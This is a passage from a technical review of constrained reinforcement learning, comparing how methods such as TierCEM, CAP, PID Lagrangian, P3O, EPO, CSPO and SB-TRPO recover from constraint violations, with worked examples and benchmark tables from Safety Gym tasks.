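*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the ranking to several constraints. It sorts policies first by the number of limits they break, then by total violation, then by return. Once enough policies meet every limit, return alone decides among them. The refit gives all kept policies equal weight, so return affects recovery only by breaking ties. The paper's pseudocode also has a reversed sign, so it sorts violations in descending order, which would put the worst policies first.

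The method was used to control a simulated car at an intersection by searching over five parameters of a driving controller. The constraints allowed the car to exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in at most 20%, be off the road in at most 10% and be in a collision in at most 5%.

Sorting first by the number of broken limits can favour a dangerous policy. Suppose policy A is in a collision in 35% of steps, which breaks that limit by 0.30, but meets the other three limits. Policy B never collides, but it is too fast in 21% of steps and too close in 21%, which breaks two limits by 0.01 each. The rule ranks A above B because A breaks fewer limits, although most people would rather ride with B. Sorting by total violation would reverse the order. The total makes sense here because all four costs are frequencies. If the costs had different units, the total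 would depend on how the designer scaled them, but the number of broken limits would not.

Lindner and colleagues used the method only to find policies under constraints they had inferred from demonstrations. They did not compare this ranking with others, so their results are not evidence that counting is the best rule.

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) describes TierCEM, which ranks constraints by priority instead. TierCEM removes the candidates that break the most important constraint, then those that break the next one, and so on. If a constraint would remove all the remaining candidates, TierCEM goes back one step and keeps the candidates that violate that constraint least. If collisions are ranked first, it would prefer policy B. One weakness is that the refit may rest on very few candidates, because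 the printed algorithm goes on to the next constraint even if only one candidate survives, whereas CCE always keeps ρn of them.

### Ranking action sequences in a learned model

The same ranking can select actions instead of policies. The agent learns a model of its environment, samples many action sequences and predicts the return and cost of each. If it predicts that enough sequences are feasible, it keeps the feasible ones with the highest return. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost. It refits the sampling distribution to the sequences it kept and repeats the process several times, then carries out the beginning of the resulting plan and plans again. The agent tries rejected sequences only in the model, so they do no harm.

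*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of planning with an ensemble of neural networks that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In the Safety Gym simulator, the method used several orders of magnitude fewer samples than model-free constrained methods. *Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* makes the planner differentiable and also applies it to a building's energy use.

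A sequence that looks feasible in the model may be unsafe in reality. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a term for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. Their method, CAP, accepts a sequence only if

predicted cost + κ · uncertainty ≤ d

After each episode, CAP adds to κ a small multiple of the real cost minus the limit d. Suppose d is 10 and a sequence has a predicted cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. The sequence is acceptable with κ = 0.5, since 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, but not with κ = 1, which gives 11. If an episode then costs 14, κ rises and the planner becomes more cautious.

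If κ is too high, every sequence may seem infeasible, and the planner minimises the penalised cost and ignores the reward. This probably explains why a fixed κ of 10 often prevented CAP from learning the task in experiments. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes every accepted policy safe with high probability, but they acknowledge that such a penalty can leave no acceptable policy. The proof does not cover the version that ranks action sequences.

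Only one of the two larger tasks used to test CAP starts from an infeasible policy. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has a speed limit, and a random policy stays well within it because it cannot run. In Car-Racing, the car must never skid, and a random policy has a cost of 159 against a limit of 0. After 200,000 steps, CAP had reduced the cost to 0.4, still slightly above the limit, with a return of 21.7. FOCOPS, a gradient-based method, had a cost of 0.8 and a return of 23.4 after a million steps.

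### When the limits block the task

Constraint-first ranking can produce a safe policy that does nothing useful. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested CCE as a planner in a simulated area where a forbidden disk blocks the lane to the goal, so the agent has to leave the lane or cross the disk. CCE satisfied both constraints in all 20 runs but never reached the goal, which is the correct result if both constraints are absolute. TierCEM, which treats progress towards the goal as the most important constraint, reached the goal in all 20 runs and violated only the less important of the other two constraints.

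In a second test, the agent had to push a T-shaped block to a target without leaving a lane or entering a forbidden disk. Here the agent could meet both limits. With exact predictions, 1,200 samples per round and the original target, CCE was as accurate as TierCEM and almost never broke a limit. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues then moved the target further away. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the version of TierCEM that ranks the disk above the lane.

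| Target position | CCE: final error | CCE: steps in disk, outside lane | TierCEM: final error | TierCEM: steps in disk, outside lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21 pixels | 0.4%, 0.3% | 21 pixels | 0.5%, 65% |
| 320 | 56 pixels | 1.5%, 1.6% | 16 pixels | 3.8%, 72% |
| 360 | 88 pixels | 3.5%, 3.3% | 31 pixels | 3.1%, 57% |

At the original target, TierCEM spent 65% of its steps outside the lane but was no more accurate than CCE, so giving the task priority led to unnecessary violations. TierCEM was more accurate only at the more distant targets.

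With a learned model of the environment, CCE's error at the original target rose from 21 to 105 pixels, while its violations stayed below 2%. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues argue that such failures occur because 300 samples rarely include a sequence that is both safe and useful. But this test changed both the model and the number of samples, so either or both could have caused the increase in error. In another variant with compatible constraints, CCE and TierCEM had almost identical errors and violations.

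The type of model error also matters. In a smaller test of TierCEM with five runs per setting, noise in the predicted distance to the constraints made the agent stop short of the goal. An error in the predicted speed led it to break the limits in three of the five runs, even though it judged each predicted position correctly.

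## Penalties and multipliers in place of a separate recovery phase

Penalty and multiplier methods subtract a weighted cost from the return and optimise the result throughout, unlike recovery steps, switching rules and constraint-first ranking, which treat infeasible policies differently from feasible ones. An infeasible policy recovers if the penalty outweighs the extra reward from unsafe behaviour. The designer no longer has to decide when recovery ends, but the weight has to be right. If it is too low, the policy stays above the limit, and if it is too high, the policy loses reward unnecessarily.

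### The Lagrangian method and its lag

The Lagrangian method learns the price, called the multiplier λ, during training. The policy takes gradient steps on

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

and after each batch the multiplier changes in proportion to the violation:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (C(π) − d) )

where η is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is above the limit and falls while it is below.

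In the two-action example, the objective is p − λ(p − 0.2), and its slope in θ is (1 − λ) · p(1 − p). While λ is below 1, every update makes the policy less safe. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. If p stayed at 0.8, λ would rise by 0.06 per update and pass 1 after 17 updates. If p went straight to 1, λ would rise by 0.08 and need 13. With exact values and a learning rate of 1 for θ, the run goes as follows:

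| Updates | λ | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 2.12 | 0.80 |
| 41 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| about 128 | 1.0 | about 0.014 |

Returning p to its starting value takes 31 updates. With 100 runs per update, the agent incurs about 2,460 units of cost above the limit before it reaches its first feasible policy. CPO's recovery steps incurred 298 units from the same start, and the largest steps in θ were about the same length for both methods.

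The excess cost follows from the update rule. Starting from 0, the multiplier equals η times the accumulated violation, as long as it has not fallen back to 0. To reach 1 with η = 0.1, the violations have to add up to 10, however the policy moves. A better policy optimiser can't reduce this total, and it may make things worse by raising p faster at the beginning.

A larger η or a higher starting value for λ would help. With η = 1, λ passes 1 after two updates, and if λ starts at 2, the first update already lowers p. But the right multiplier is not known in advance. In a test by Belouadah and colleagues, high starting values often made the Lagrangian method too cautious, while low ones could lead to long violations or oscillating costs. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for the method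 have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Overshoot and oscillation

When the policy in the table first becomes feasible, the multiplier λ is 2.46, although the correct value is 1. Each update can lower it only by η times the unused part of the limit, a decrease of at most 0.02. The policy therefore keeps moving towards "slow" for nearly 90 more updates and loses almost all its return. When p starts to rise, λ is already falling towards 0, and about 100 updates later the policy crosses the limit again with no penalty in place.

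The multiplier peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues recognised this lag from control engineering. The multiplier update is an integral controller for the cost, which means it responds to the accumulated error, and integral controllers behave this way when badly tuned.

They also give the equation of motion for very small updates to both, which describes an oscillator damped by the curvature of the return and the cost. In the two-action example, return and cost are the same function of θ, so at λ = 1 their curvatures cancel and the oscillation does not die down. Most real tasks probably have some damping, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments.

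### PID control of the multiplier

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms to the multiplier. Let Δ be the current violation, I the accumulated violation (never below 0), and ∂ the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. Then

λ = max( 0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂ )

The proportional term responds to the violation at once and fades as the policy recovers. The derivative term responds to rising cost even below the limit, so it can slow the increase before the cost exceeds the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 recovers the ordinary method, with K_I as its step size.

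In the two-action example with K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1, p peaks at 0.82 instead of 0.91 and starts to fall at the seventh update. With K_P = 2, the multiplier starts at 1.26, so the first update lowers the cost. The derivative term also raises the multiplier once at the start, because the published algorithm sets the previous cost to 0 and so counts the whole initial cost as an increase.

Proportional control does not lower the minimum total violation, however. At the limit, Δ and ∂ are both 0, so the integral term alone must supply the correct multiplier. Before the policy can settle there, the violations must add up to at least 1/K_I = 10. The damping spreads this total over smaller violations and avoids much of the extra violation caused by overshooting. Lowering the minimum requires raising K_I or starting I above 0.

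The experiments suggest that damping makes a higher K_I easier to use. Without a proportional term, raising K_I shortened the oscillations and eventually eliminated them, but the return fell. The multiplier jumped between extremes, so many updates optimized almost entirely for cost or almost entirely for reward. With K_P = 0.25 or 1, costs were steadier and returns stayed relatively high over a wide range of K_I. When Stooke and colleagues compared final return with total violation over training, proportional control achieved combinations of high return and low violation that the ordinary method did not. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

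Two further changes help with scale. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ prevents a large multiplier from producing huge policy steps. Stooke and colleagues also multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, so that the two have equal influence when λ = 1. In a navigation task with a limit of 25, this made the learning curves nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. With this scaling, 1 also seems a natural starting value for the multiplier, though their experiments started from 0.

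Even with a responsive multiplier, the policy update still depends on learned cost estimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared such estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for both CPO and the PID method, and found them consistently too low. Noise in the estimates makes some actions look safer than they are, and a policy that minimises estimated cost tends to choose those actions. Their remedy stores unsafe states from recent training and adds a cost when the agent comes close to one. This reduced violations while keeping returns similar.

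### A cost limit of zero

If costs are never negative and the limit d is 0, the violation C(π) − d is never negative, so the multiplier λ rises whenever the agent incurs any cost and never falls. In the two-action example with a limit of 0, p approaches 0 but the sigmoid never reaches it, so λ keeps rising slowly. If some accidents are unavoidable, λ grows by at least a fixed amount per update, and the reward eventually has almost no influence on the policy.

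PID control has the same problem because its integral term cannot fall. The uncertainty weight κ in the planner CAP also has this problem on the Car-Racing task, where the limit was 0. A zero limit also rules out strict feasibility, so the bound on the correct multiplier becomes infinite. Two practical remedies are to use a small positive limit or to cap λ, though the cap must be high enough for λ to enforce the limit.

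### Exact penalties

A fixed price avoids the lag. Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, minimises

−(surrogate return) + κ · Σᵢ max( 0, surrogate violation of limit i )

The penalty is zero inside the feasible set, where P3O is an ordinary PPO update. Outside the set, each violated limit contributes its cost gradient, multiplied by κ, starting with the first update. The penalty is defined for any starting policy, unlike the log barrier, and has one term for each limit.

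The penalty is exact: a finite κ is enough to make the best penalised policy also the best feasible one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for κ at least as large as the largest correct multiplier, but the inequality should be strict. In the two-action example the correct multiplier is 1, and with κ = 1 the objective above the limit is p − (p − 0.2) = 0.2, so every infeasible policy ties with the best feasible one. Their proof also assumes that the best feasible policy minimises the Lagrangian, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. Gradient descent can still get stuck with an exact penalty, as the robot at the ravine did.

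With κ below 1 in the two-action example, p rises towards 1 and never falls, because nothing increases κ. With κ = 2 and a learning rate of 1, the policy becomes feasible after 14 updates and about 430 units of excess cost. With κ = 20, it becomes feasible after one update, but the same κ overcorrects small violations. If p reaches 0.21, the next update reduces it to 0.011, and p then takes about 90 updates of pure reward improvement to return to the limit.

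PPO's clipping reduces this danger by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round of updates. P3O applies clipping to both reward and cost. A large κ also multiplies any error in the cost estimate, and clipping does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from using the current policy's states grows in proportion to κ, the number of constraints and √δ, where δ is the KL divergence of the update.

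Because the correct multiplier is unknown, P3O provides two ways to choose κ. The first increases κ step by step within each policy update, up to a maximum. The second rescales reward and cost advantages to a standard range, and with this rescaling a single fixed κ worked well across the tasks tested. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses the rescaled version with a separate adjustable coefficient for each constraint. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses P3O's objective outside the feasible set and an approximation of C-TRPO's safety-aware trust region inside it. It changes the coefficient on a linear schedule.

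In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, with five runs per method, P3O had the highest return on both single-constraint tasks:

| Method | AntCircle (limit 50): return, cost | PointGather (limit 0.5): return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 254, 46 | 4.57, 0.51 |
| CPO | 214, 58 | 3.11, 0.73 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 190, 28 | 3.49, 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232, 35 | 3.14, 0.51 |

P3O's cost on PointGather is slightly over the limit, but well within the margin of error. A third task, in which a robot must avoid both small hazards and large pillars, tested an infeasible start more directly. The untrained robot broke the limit on hazards but hardly ever hit a pillar, because it rarely got that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit began to constrain it too. P3O met both limits by the end without a separate recovery phase.

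### Quadratic and exterior penalties

P3O's penalty has the same slope at a violation of 0.01 as at 0.6. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that this slope is too weak for severe violations. A quadratic penalty gets steeper as the violation grows, but its slope is zero at the limit. In the two-action example, the objective p − (p − 0.2)²/μ has its maximum at p = 0.2 + μ/2. With μ = 0.1, the policy settles at p = 0.25, which is still infeasible, and halving μ only halves the violation.

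Their method, exterior penalty policy optimisation (EPO), therefore combines the two. Let F be the violation after rescaling, or 0 if the policy is feasible. The penalty is

(1/μ) · ( αF + (1 − α)F² )

EPO uses α = 1 for F up to ½, which makes the penalty linear near the limit. A finite coefficient 1/μ is then enough, provided it is larger than the correct multiplier. EPO uses α = 0.5 for F between ½ and 1, and α = 0 beyond that, where the penalty is purely quadratic. At F = 2, the penalty is four times as steep as it is near the limit. Two learned cost estimators supply the linear and quadratic parts.

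EPO lowers μ during training, which increases the penalty for violating the constraint. In theory, this never increases the cost of an infeasible policy if α stays fixed, and the policies approach the best feasible one. That result assumes that the algorithm finds the global optimum for each μ, which policy search cannot guarantee.

The practical version also replaces the sharp corner at the limit with a smooth curve, log(1 + eˣ), where x is the surrogate violation. This makes gradients easier to compute, but the curve is still positive when x is negative, so EPO penalises feasible policies too. The size of this penalty depends on the scale of the costs. In the two-action example with α = 1 and 1/μ = 10, the smooth penalty would drive p to 0 if applied to the raw costs.

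Augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO) adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian method instead. As Belouadah and colleagues describe it, the total weight on the cost gradient is

max( 0, λ + σ · (C(π) − d) )

where σ is the penalty coefficient. The quadratic part responds immediately, as the proportional term does in PID control. Once λ is positive, the penalty also starts before the policy reaches the limit. At the limit, λ provides the remaining weight, so a finite σ can enforce the constraint exactly.

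However, σ is also the multiplier's step size. In the two-action example, the first update lowers the cost only if 0.6σ is above 1. With σ = 2 the policy is feasible after six updates, but by then λ has grown to about 5, and p falls to about 0.03 before it recovers. A smaller σ would reduce the overshoot but bring back the lag.

### The shortest step back to the limit

In constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), the multiplier keeps its own step size, and a separate term corrects violations according to how strongly the cost responds to the policy parameters, measured by the length of the cost gradient b. The shorter this gradient is, the further the policy has to move to remove a given violation.

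CSPO starts from the shortest change in the parameters that would remove a fraction α of the violation c, if the cost were linear:

minimise ½‖Δ‖² subject to c + bᵀΔ = (1 − α) · c

The shortest step must be parallel to b, since any sideways movement adds length without changing the predicted cost. Substituting Δ = −νb into the constraint gives ν = αc/‖b‖², so

Δ = −α · (c / ‖b‖²) · b

With α = 1 this is PCPO's projection from the current policy, with distance measured between parameters. CSPO doesn't make the jump directly. It adds a penalty whose gradient at the current parameters has exactly this size:

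q(θ) = (α/2) · w · max( 0, g(θ) )², with w = 1 / (‖b‖² + ε)

Here g(θ) is the surrogate violation and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. CSPO computes w once per batch and holds it fixed while the policy takes its gradient steps. The policy also pays the ordinary multiplier, so the total weight on the cost gradient, the effective multiplier, is

λ + α · w · max( 0, g(θ) )

In the two-action example with α = 0.3, c is 0.6 and b is 0.16, so w is about 39. The effective multiplier therefore starts at 0.3 × 39 × 0.6 ≈ 7, even though λ is 0. The first step lowers the cost, taking p from 0.8 to 0.60 with a learning rate of 1. Without the weight (w = 1), the effective multiplier would be 0.18 and p would rise.

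### When the correction is strong enough

Belouadah and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, the violation falls if

g > δ / (α · w · ‖b‖²)

where δ is the largest reward gradient times the largest cost gradient near the current policy. (This δ is unrelated to the trust region.) Since w‖b‖² is close to 1, the condition is roughly g > δ/α. At p = 0.8 the threshold is 0.0256/0.3 ≈ 0.085, and the violation is seven times that. The condition assumes the worst case, where the reward gradient points straight towards higher cost. That is true of the two-action example, but where reward and safety conflict less, the violation can fall below the threshold too.

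The correction is a quadratic penalty, so it weakens near the limit. If λ stayed at 0, p would stop falling at about 0.39 with α = 0.3, nearly twice the limit, and at about 0.24 with α = 0.85. The multiplier has to bring p down the rest of the way. As in the Lagrangian method, with a multiplier step size of 0.1, the violations must add up to at least 10 before the policy can settle at the limit. CSPO makes the early violations much smaller, but the last part of the recovery can be slow unless the multiplier's step size is larger.

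The fraction α therefore sets how small a violation must be before CSPO prioritizes reward. In tests on PointGoal, a larger α restored feasibility faster but temporarily limited the reward. Belouadah and colleagues recommend a large α for sudden, severe violations and a small one for violations that build up gradually. They also tried setting α to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1, which removes the need to tune it by hand. Feasibility was about as good as with a fixed α, but the rewards were not consistently better.

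The weight makes CSPO insensitive to the units of cost. If every cost and the limit were ten times larger, the correction would move the parameters by the same amount. The balance between reward and correction still depends on the scale of the reward. With rewards ten times larger in the two-action example, the reward part of the first step would be 1.6 and the correction 1.125, so p would rise. The gradient ratio used by Stooke and colleagues adjusts for both scales.

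Flat regions are the main danger, as they are for PCPO. At p = 0.99, the correction with α = 0.3 would lower θ by about 24, far past the limit. CSPO makes such a jump less likely by limiting w to a fixed range, averaging it over recent batches and using PPO's clipping. The cap on w can also make recovery from a nearly deterministic policy slower than the formula implies.

The correction disappears at every feasible point, so CSPO has the same KKT points as the original problem. Assuming strict feasibility, exact gradients and a bounded multiplier, an idealised version reaches an ε-approximate KKT point in a number of updates that grows as 1/ε⁶. This guarantees approximate local optimality.

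### Results on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on five locomotion and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The cost limit was 25 in every task, and each method had five runs of 10 million steps. CSPO used α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. For CSPO and four of the other methods, the table gives return / cost over the last 100 rounds of training, averaged over the middle half of the results. PPO-Lagrangian is the ordinary multiplier method.

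| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | EPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 2,755 / 13.9 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 5,746 / 13.1 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,102 / 10.9 | 2,749 / 15.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,340 / 12.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
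| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 64.3 / 30.5 | 67.1 / 24.7 | 41.9 / 19.2 | 68.2 / 16.5 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.14 / 24.2 | 0.65 / 34.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

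CSPO was the only one of the five methods whose average cost was under the limit in all nine tasks. Among the methods in the table that met the limit, it had the highest return on every task except HalfCheetah, where PID, C-TRPO, EPO and FOCOPS (return 2,871, cost 20.3) all did better. CSPO's cost on HalfCheetah was well below the limit, so α = 0.85 may have been too cautious for that task.

Some methods got higher returns than CSPO by exceeding the cost limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's return was slightly higher, at a cost of 26.8. On CarButton, IPO reached a return of 1.13 at a cost of about 35, and CPO reached 0.85 at about 33. A designer who could accept a higher limit would need to run CSPO at that limit too before choosing a method.

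Several of CSPO's leads are within the uncertainty of five runs. Its 95% intervals overlap with PPO-Lagrangian's on Ant, PointButton and PointGoal. APPO was also close on PointGoal, with a return of 23.1 at a cost of 24.3. CSPO's lead over APPO is more informative than its lead over PPO-Lagrangian, because CSPO without its gradient weight is nearly the same kind of method as APPO. On Ant, APPO had a return of 2,961 at about the same cost as CSPO.

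The other methods' results also depend on their settings. PID had returns of about 6 on CarGoal and PointGoal, compared with 28 and 22 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID becomes the ordinary Lagrangian method when its proportional and derivative gains are set to 0, so its low returns are probably due to unsuitable gains. CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's step size and starting value, although a starting value of 0.1 made it overly cautious and kept its cost below the limit.

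Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the best α depends on the task and that the weight w needs an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to get when accidents are rare or the cost changes abruptly. Noise also tends to make the squared length of an estimated gradient too large, which could make w too small and weaken the correction in a network with many parameters.

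## Keeping some reward improvement during recovery

Penalty and multiplier methods keep the reward in the objective at every update, while CPO's recovery step drops it until the limit is within reach. When the violation is large, dropping the reward can sacrifice too much of it for the reduction in violation, as in the two-parameter example used earlier for CPO. More seriously, the quickest way to avoid accidents may be to stay away from the places where the reward is, and an agent that learns to do this may never learn how to act safely there.

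### How cost-only recovery can cap the return

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove this with an example of two successive decisions. In the first state, the agent either stops or goes on to a second state, which brings a reward. In the second state, one action is safe and the other causes an accident. The cost limit is zero.

Let x be the probability of going on and y the probability of the unsafe action. If we leave out discounting and set the reward and the accident cost to 1, the return is x and the cost is xy. The best policy always goes on and acts safely (x = 1, y = 0), for a return of 1 and a cost of 0. CPO never reaches this policy if it starts with x and y strictly between 0 and 1, for two reasons.

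The recovery phase never ends because the ordinary update never has a solution. If a new policy gives zero probability to an action the current policy still takes, the KL divergence from the current policy to the new one is infinite, so no trust region contains the new policy. x and y therefore stay above zero, and so does the cost.

A recovery step can never raise x. If one did, another step could make the same change to y and leave x unchanged. That step would have a lower cost, because y is above zero and fewer runs would reach the second state. It would also stay closer to the current policy, and so within the trust region. So the step that raised x could not have been the lowest-cost step in that region. The return during recovery therefore cannot exceed the initial value of x.

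It usually ends up lower than that. For small steps, the H⁻¹b update lowers the log-odds of going on by y times as much as it lowers the log-odds of the unsafe action. By the time y reaches zero, the odds of going on have fallen to (1 − y₀) times their initial value, where y₀ is the initial value of y. From x = y = 0.5, x falls to 1/3. From x = 0.5 and y = 0.9, it falls to 0.09. The more likely the agent initially is to take the unsafe action in the second state, the more recovery reduces its odds of going there.

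The cap is permanent only if the limit is zero. With a limit of 0.1 and the start x = y = 0.5, small recovery steps reach the limit at x = 0.4 and y = 0.25. CPO then returns to its ordinary update, which raises x and lowers y to compensate, so the return can still approach 1, although cost-only recovery has wasted some updates. Sampling also weakens the cap, because once accidents are rare enough that a batch contains none, the estimated cost is zero and CPO takes a reward step.

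### Requiring a fraction of the largest cost reduction

Wagner and colleagues propose safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), which requires each update to achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, where β is a number between 0 and 1 called the safety bias. The update maximises the return among the policies in the trust region that meet this requirement. The lowest-cost policy in the trust region always meets it, so the update always has a solution and the method needs no separate recovery phase.

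With β = 1, the update must achieve the whole reduction. If it can reach a zero-cost policy, it is the same as CPO's ordinary update with a cost limit of zero. Otherwise, it is CPO's recovery step, except that it chooses the policy with the highest reward among those with equally low cost. With β below 1, the update can use part of the permitted policy change for other purposes. In the two-state example, the agent can use that part to make the second state safer instead of avoiding it.

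For a neural network, SB-TRPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO, under which M = √(2δs). It computes two full-length steps: Δ_R, the TRPO step that raises the return most, and Δ_C, CPO's recovery step. The update is a mixture of the two:

Δ = (1 − μ) · Δ_R + μ · Δ_C, with μ = (R + βM) / (R + M)

where R = bᵀΔ_R is the predicted change in cost from the reward step alone. If the reward step already lowers the cost by more than βM, μ is 0. Otherwise, the formula gives the smallest μ that meets the requirement, which can be checked by substitution: the predicted change in cost is (1 − μ)R − μM = −βM. Both steps lie in the trust region, and since the region is convex, so does every mixture. A line search then shortens the step until the measured KL divergence is at most δ and the surrogate cost is no higher than before.

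The mixture is only an approximation to the best update. It lies on the straight line between two points on the surface of the trust region, so it passes through the interior and leaves some of the permitted change unused. Let φ be the angle between the reward and cost gradients, measured with H⁻¹, so that cos φ = r/√(qs) in the notation used for CPO. As a share of what a full reward step would gain, the predicted change in return is

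1 − β − cos φ

for the mixture, as long as μ is above 0. The exact solution would give √(1 − β²) · sin φ − β · cos φ. If reward and cost do not affect each other (cos φ = 0) and β = 0.75, the mixture gains 25% of a full reward step and the exact solution 66%. Wagner and colleagues derive the exact solution too, but avoid it because its coefficients are numerically fragile when H is large or ill-conditioned.

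In the two-state example at x = y = 0.5, going on leads to accidents half of the time, and cos φ is 0.58. The mixture with β = 0.75 therefore still lowers the return at first, though less than a recovery step does. With small steps, x falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. By then y has fallen to about 0.11 and the conflict has weakened, so x starts to rise, and nothing stops it from rising to 1.

### What the theorems cover

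Wagner and colleagues prove one result for the idealised update and another for the mixture.

The idealised result holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, from any starting policy. It assumes that each update finds the best policy in the trust region, which requires knowing the exact return and cost of every candidate. If 0 < β ≤ 1, the cost converges to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. If β is also below 1, the return converges to the best return among the policies with that lowest cost. The result does not require strict feasibility. It gives no rate of convergence, so it cannot be used to predict how many updates recovery takes.

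The proof shows why β = 1 fails. It mixes policies by averaging how often they take each action in each state, so the return and cost of a mixture are exact averages. Suppose the updates approached a policy with the lowest cost but less than the best return. Adding a little of the best policy to it gives a policy π′ with the same cost and a higher return. Now take a late policy in the sequence and move it a fraction β of the way towards π′. This closes a fraction β of its gap to the lowest possible cost, enough to meet the update's requirement. The update could therefore have chosen this mixture and achieved a higher return, which is a contradiction. With β = 1, the mixture is π′ itself. If π′ never takes an action that the current policy still takes, such as the unsafe action in the two-state example, the KL divergence is infinite and the update cannot choose π′.

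The result for the mixture assumes exact gradients and a sufficiently small step. If the cost gradient is not zero, the cost falls. The return does not fall, provided that β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero and the recovery step Δ_C would not lower the return on its own. But in that case, CPO's recovery step would not lower the return either, at least to first order. SB-TRPO adds some progress on reward during recovery. Where safety and reward conflict, this result gives no guarantee about the return. They always conflict in the two-state example, since going on more often always adds cost, so only the idealised result applies to it.

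### When reward and cost are directly opposed

In the two-action example used throughout, return and cost are the same function of θ. Then cos φ = 1, and the predicted change in return is −β. At p = 0.8 with δ = 0.01, Δ_R is +0.354 and Δ_C is −0.354, which gives μ = 0.875 and

Δ = 0.125 × 0.354 − 0.875 × 0.354 ≈ −0.265

This step is 75% as long as the recovery step and points in the same direction. The exact solution gives the same step, because with one parameter there is no perpendicular direction in which to use the rest of the trust region. Recovery is slower, with no benefit in return. The policy gets below 0.2 after 13 updates instead of 10, and with 100 runs per update it incurs about 390 units of cost above the limit, compared with 298 for CPO.

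After that, SB-TRPO would continue towards p = 0, because it always aims for the lowest achievable cost. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly support positive limits. A natural extension, which they did not test, would be to require a cost reduction equal to the smaller of βM and the current violation. Close to the limit, this would be CPO's ordinary update.

### Results with a limit of zero

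Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They ran each algorithm five times for 20 million steps per run. SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 on every task, and the other algorithms had a cost limit of 0. The table gives safe reward / safety probability. Safe reward is the average return when episodes with a violation count as 0, and safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation.

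| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.81 |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 0.79 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −0.49 / 0.78 |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 0.71 | −1.3 / 0.93 | −1.2 / 0.88 | −0.19 / 0.89 |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 0.68 | −1.3 / 0.86 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.79 |
| Car Goal | 1.4 / 0.66 | −0.73 / 0.82 | −1.9 / 0.89 | 0.23 / 0.75 |
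| Hopper | 860 / 1.0 | 880 / 1.0 | 4.2 / 1.0 | 72 / 0.60 |
| Swimmer | 48 / 0.98 | −3.8 / 0.99 | −18 / 0.97 | 1.3 / 0.33 |

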